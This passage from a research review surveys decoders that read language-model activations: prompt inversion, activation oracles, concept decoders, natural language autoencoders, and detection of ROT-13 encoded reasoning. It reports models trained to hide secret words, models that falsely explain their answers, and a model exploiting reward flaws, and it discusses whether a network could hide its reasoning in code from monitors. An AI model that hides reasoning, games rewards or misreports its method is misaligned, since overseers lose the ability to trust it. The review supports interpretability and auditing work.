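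Completely fixed random directions are a cleaner comparison. They matched normally trained ones at predicting a labelled concept from a single feature, with an accuracy of 0.70 for both. They were worse at reconstruction, explaining 58 per cent of the variance instead of 85. They also scored lower, at 0.57 to 0.62 instead of 0.72 to 0.74, when researchers used the features to change one fact in the model's output without changing others.

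## What decoders recover from trained language models

Indirect scores can't confirm what a decoder has found, but researchers can check its output directly when they already know the right answer, either because it is the text of the model's prompt or because they trained the model to keep it secret.

### The whole prompt, one token at a time

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model's activations almost always determine its prompt. The theorem applies to the activation vector at the prompt's last token, in transformers with smooth activation functions (which excludes ReLU). If the weights are initialized randomly and trained for a finite number of gradient steps, then with probability 1 no two prompts produce the same vector.

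The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights would copy a token that differs between the prompts into the last position. Random weights therefore give the two prompts different vectors with probability 1. Gradient steps can't map a region with volume into a set without any, so the result still holds after training.

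The theorem treats activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so prompts longer than about 3,900 tokens outnumber the possible vectors, and some must produce the same one. Such collisions seem to be rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts and found none. The smallest distance between two prompts' activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62, far above their collision threshold of one millionth.

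The paper also gives an algorithm, SIPIT, for finding the prompt that the activations determine. It needs one layer's activation vectors at every position of the prompt. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the tokens in order. It runs the model on candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and does the same for each later position.

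SIPIT needs at most T × V trials to recover a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens. For ten tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 1.3 million trials, although there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts. In practice it needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to rank the candidates. On Llama it tried about 270 candidates per token, or about 0.21 per cent of the vocabulary. The table shows average times per prompt on one A100 graphics chip. The two larger models had weights rounded to 4 bits.

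| Model | Tokens | Method | Time | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 20 | SIPIT | 28 s | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 20 | SIPIT with candidates in random order | 3,890 s | 100% |
| GPT-2 Small | 20 | HardPrompts, an earlier gradient search | 6,133 s | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 10 | SIPIT | 112 s | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | SIPIT | 549 s | 100% |

The method also tolerates noise, as long as the error in each vector is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' vectors.

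### Why the last position alone is different

The last vector depends on all the tokens together. To test a candidate for the first token against it, SIPIT would need the right guess for every other token, so the search would no longer split into short steps. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise distinguishes models that give every input a different output from models for which an inverse can be found in practice. It adds that an input generated to match a model's output may not resemble the original at all.

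The discrete exponential shows how large this difference can be. Suppose a network reads the binary digits of x from left to right and, at each position, stores 5 to the power of the number read so far, modulo 23. For x = 6, or 110 in binary, the numbers read are 1, 3 and 6, so the network stores 5, 10 and 8. An observer who sees all three values can test one digit at a time:

| Position | Stored value | Value if the digit were 0 | Value if the digit were 1 | Digit |
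|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 0 |

With 2,048 digits this takes at most 4,096 trials. An observer who sees only the last value has to solve the discrete logarithm problem.

SIPIT is therefore compatible with Marshall and Kirchner's argument, in which the decoder has access only to the network's final layer. It is also compatible with the proofs that inverting networks is NP-hard, because those proofs use hand-built ReLU networks that compress the whole input into one or two numbers.

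If the activations at every position are available, any concept that is quick to compute from the prompt has a fast decoder. This matters for privacy because storing a model's activations in effect stores the user's text. It is less useful for interpretability because researchers usually already have the prompt and want to know what the model has computed from it.

### Decoders trained to answer questions

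Several groups have trained language models to put activations into words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, inserted activation vectors from a target model into a copy of the same model and trained the copy to answer questions about them. The training data had about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target's instructions, such as what tone it should adopt
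- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a review is positive
- requests for the tokens just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original model, and the prompts didn't contain the word. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On models that follow hidden instructions in their prompts, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the best earlier method of this kind scored 52 per cent.

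The oracles are often wrong, and they answer even with little evidence because their training didn't teach them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that their answers can also be vague, and proposes better conversational training data and using activations from several layers at once. Training can also leave an oracle unable to read particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes this problem in oracles whose training differed only in which model supplied the activations.

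*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made the answers easier to check by placing a bottleneck between the activations and the language model. An encoder computes 32,768 weighted sums of the activations at each token, each treated as a concept, and passes on only the 16 largest. The language model is trained to predict the next stretch of text using only these sums, so ordinary web text serves as training data. After 72 million tokens, the researchers trained it further on questions about what the target model assumes about its user. Each answer depends on only a few concepts, so people can look up which ones were active.

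Huang and colleagues tested the decoder by asking Llama-3.1-8B for prime numbers it couldn't work out, such as the 9,950th, and putting the answer in the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked how it had found the number, the model tended to make up a clever trick. The decoder, which saw only activations from the user's message, was much more likely to mention the shortcut. In another test, they got the model to describe harmful acts by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful act 50 per cent of the time, while every other method they tried scored below 30 per cent.

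The bottleneck can also remove information that the decoder needs. On a more complicated trick, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the score, even though the decoder had never trained without it. The concepts stopped improving after around 100 million tokens of training data.

Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9 when asked which is larger. About 30 per cent of the time, the decoder's output linked the model's activations to times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active on over 90 per cent of these questions, which helped to confirm this surprising link. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons for dates corrects the error.

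### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

Question-answering decoders need training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this need with two language models. One describes an activation vector in up to about 500 tokens of text, and the other predicts the vector from that description. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate predictions. By the end of training, the predictions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the original vectors.

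The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, checked the descriptions against five kinds of known facts. Scores rose during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task with activations from Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses. Opus was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description mentioned a plan to rhyme it with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt a vector from each version, and added the difference between the vectors to the model's activations. About half the time, the couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house".

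The descriptions contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stays roughly flat during training. For example, a description for a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims are more reliable when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim from a description usually damages the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

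The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 576 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens, so researchers usually sample a few positions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be false. For example, if the model that writes the descriptions called every French text German and every German text French, the model that reads them could learn the same swap and still reconstruct the activations perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. But the swap would also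 survive paraphrase and translation, so detecting it requires comparing the descriptions with known facts.

The reward can also fail to separate two different descriptions. Suppose one description fits the activation vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally well, and another fits (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally well. The best single guess is (0, 0) in both cases, with a squared error of 1, so both descriptions get the same reward. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore rewards a description for predicting the whole range of activations that fit it. In tests on three families of models, this change kept the gains in useful information while slowing the growth of false claims.

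### What later tests found

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that is in a model's activations but missing from its answers. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, extracts from old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the learner's native language. They then repeated the questions, replacing the text with descriptions of four to eight activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the question. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better still from the text alone, so the facts could be inferred from the text, and Qwen's activations contained more of them than its answers did.

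Descriptions can also reveal what further training has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted an original model's activations from those of versions trained to keep a word secret, then described the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of these versions.

Reading a chain of reasoning is harder. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* tested publicly available autoencoders on models that had to answer maths problems without writing out any steps. It concluded that the autoencoders' descriptions reveal the steps "possibly, but definitely not reliably".

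Decoders have also failed to predict what causes a model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested predictions of how edits to a prompt would change a model's response. None of the three activation-based tools did better than a predictor that had only the transcript, even after an AI system spent a night optimising how to use them. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but an autoencoder's descriptions stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

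### Reasoning written in ROT-13

Decoders can also be tested on a code that the model itself uses. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13 and its final answers in English. ROT-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "stay" becomes "fgnl" (*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, 2024). Training used 85,500 examples and took about 25 hours on five GPUs. The trained model answered 72 per cent of 50 two-step questions correctly. One question required the model to identify the first American woman in space (Sally Ride), her state of birth, and that state's capital.

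The decoder was the logit lens, which needs no labels. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the last layer's activations by a table of weights, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same table to an earlier layer. At around layer 58 of 80, the highest-scoring token was often the English version of the word the model was about to write in ROT-13. Each reading takes one matrix multiplication, about a billion operations for a model of this size.

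Fang and Marks automatically turned these readings into full sentences. They listed the top token at each position, dropped repetitions and low-scoring tokens, and used a small language model to restore the damaged text. A larger model compared the result with the true reasoning. Readings from layer 58 scored much higher than readings from layer 40, although the same small model restored both. Most of the content can't have come from the small model, because it would have added that content for both layers.

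Fang and Marks also built probes for concepts such as "Sally Ride" from activations on plain English. The probes responded where the encoded reasoning discussed the same person. The model seems to have kept its English representations and added a translation step near the end. Fang and Marks warn that their training method may have encouraged this, because they made only small changes to a model that already reasoned in English. A code that developed during reinforcement learning might not map onto English words as neatly.

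ROT-13 provides no cryptographic security, since it has no key and applying it twice restores the original text. Even a cipher that replaces letters according to a secret table is easy to break from letter frequencies, although there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables. The randomised encryption in Marshall and Kirchner's argument leaves no such regularities for a fast algorithm to use.

The experiment can't test whether a network could hide its reasoning behind a code that is hard to break, since anyone could have decoded the written text directly. It is still useful because the logit lens recovered the English without using the cipher's rule. The logit lens could also work with a much stronger cipher if the network still formed the words in English first and encrypted them in its last layers, but Fang and Marks didn't test one.

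### When the decoder works out the answer itself

A language model used as a decoder can draw on its own knowledge when it answers. If it detects "Japan" in the activations and is asked about the currency, it can answer "yen" even if the target model did not represent the yen. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested how much of the reported success could come from this.

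One experiment compared a trained question-answering decoder with an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B that was given only the prompt. In a third condition, a separate model reconstructed the prompt from the activations, and the ordinary copy answered from the reconstruction. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Fact asked for | Decoder with activations | Ordinary model with prompt | Ordinary model with reconstructed prompt |
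|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Food's country | 45% | 58% | 59% |
| Athlete's position | 66% | 59% | 58% |
| Athlete's sport | 84% | 76% | 76% |
| Product's company | 67% | 67% | 68% |
| Star's constellation | 41% | 43% | 42% |

The decoder and the ordinary model given the prompt both averaged 64 per cent across the six tasks, so these tasks can't show that the decoder reads anything except the prompt.

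A stricter control is to train the target model on facts the decoder has not learned. Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained a target model on their biographies. When the attributes fitted the person's name, the decoder got the country right 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the attributes between people, this fell to 3 per cent, and the decoder's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With made-up countries and foods, the decoder scored zero on every attribute.

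They also reversed the test by teaching the invented facts to the decoder instead of the target. A decoder that reported only the target's knowledge would score zero, but this one scored between 12 and 45 per cent, depending on the attribute.

The activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues did somewhat better on shuffled biographies. For three open models, they answered correctly about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for an untrained copy. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered correctly 35 per cent of the time. The secret-word tests also prevent the oracle from answering from its own knowledge, because it never learned the word. An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lacks this safeguard. Their autoencoder revealed that a model had learned to exploit known flaws in its reward system, but they had built the autoencoder from that same model, so the autoencoder had already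 learned about the flaws.

Another control keeps the question fixed but swaps in activations from a different text. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) does this with a fixed list of candidate answers and checks whether their ranking changes. If the ranking stays the same, the decoder is guessing from the candidates. For longer descriptions, *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately, because a description can be right about the topic and wrong about everything else.

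### Successes and failures as evidence about hardness

A decoder that works out the answer from a recovered prompt is misleading about what the target model represents, but it is still evidence against hardness, because reading "Japan" from the activations and then supplying "yen" is a fast way to get the currency. A decoder fails to decode anything only if it ignores the activations, for example by answering "pizza" because many people like pizza. Exchanging activations is therefore the most important control for hardness, while the planted facts matter more for interpretability.

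Even when a decoder fully succeeds, the result applies only to the concepts and inputs tested. The secret-keeping models were trained to avoid saying a particular word, but not to store it in a form that decoders can't read.

Failures are harder to interpret. Bazzani and Mossing suggest three reasons why a description may omit something, and each fits some of their results:

- The information may not be in the activations. Scores for a blogger's age, and for whether a misleading hint had changed the model's answer, stopped improving early in training, and better decoders didn't help.
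- Training may not reward the decoder for reporting it. Scores for mathematical methods and for a book's period rose and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving.
- The decoder may not have learned to report it yet. Scores for secret words and artificially injected concepts kept rising for most of the training.

None of these reasons involves computational hardness, although a concept that no fast decoder could read would produce the same low scores. Li and colleagues' invented biographies illustrate the first reason. A model may look up a person's favourite food only when someone asks about it, so the activations for the name alone wouldn't contain the answer.

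The first reason needs qualifying for the hint, because if the activations determine the prompt, they also determine whether the answer would have been different without the hint. Someone with the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position could recover the prompt with SIPIT, delete the hint and run the model again. SIPIT needed 55 seconds per token on Llama, so recovering a 3,000-token prompt would take about two days. The activations contain the information and a polynomial-time decoder can extract it, but a decoder that describes a single activation vector in one pass may never find it.
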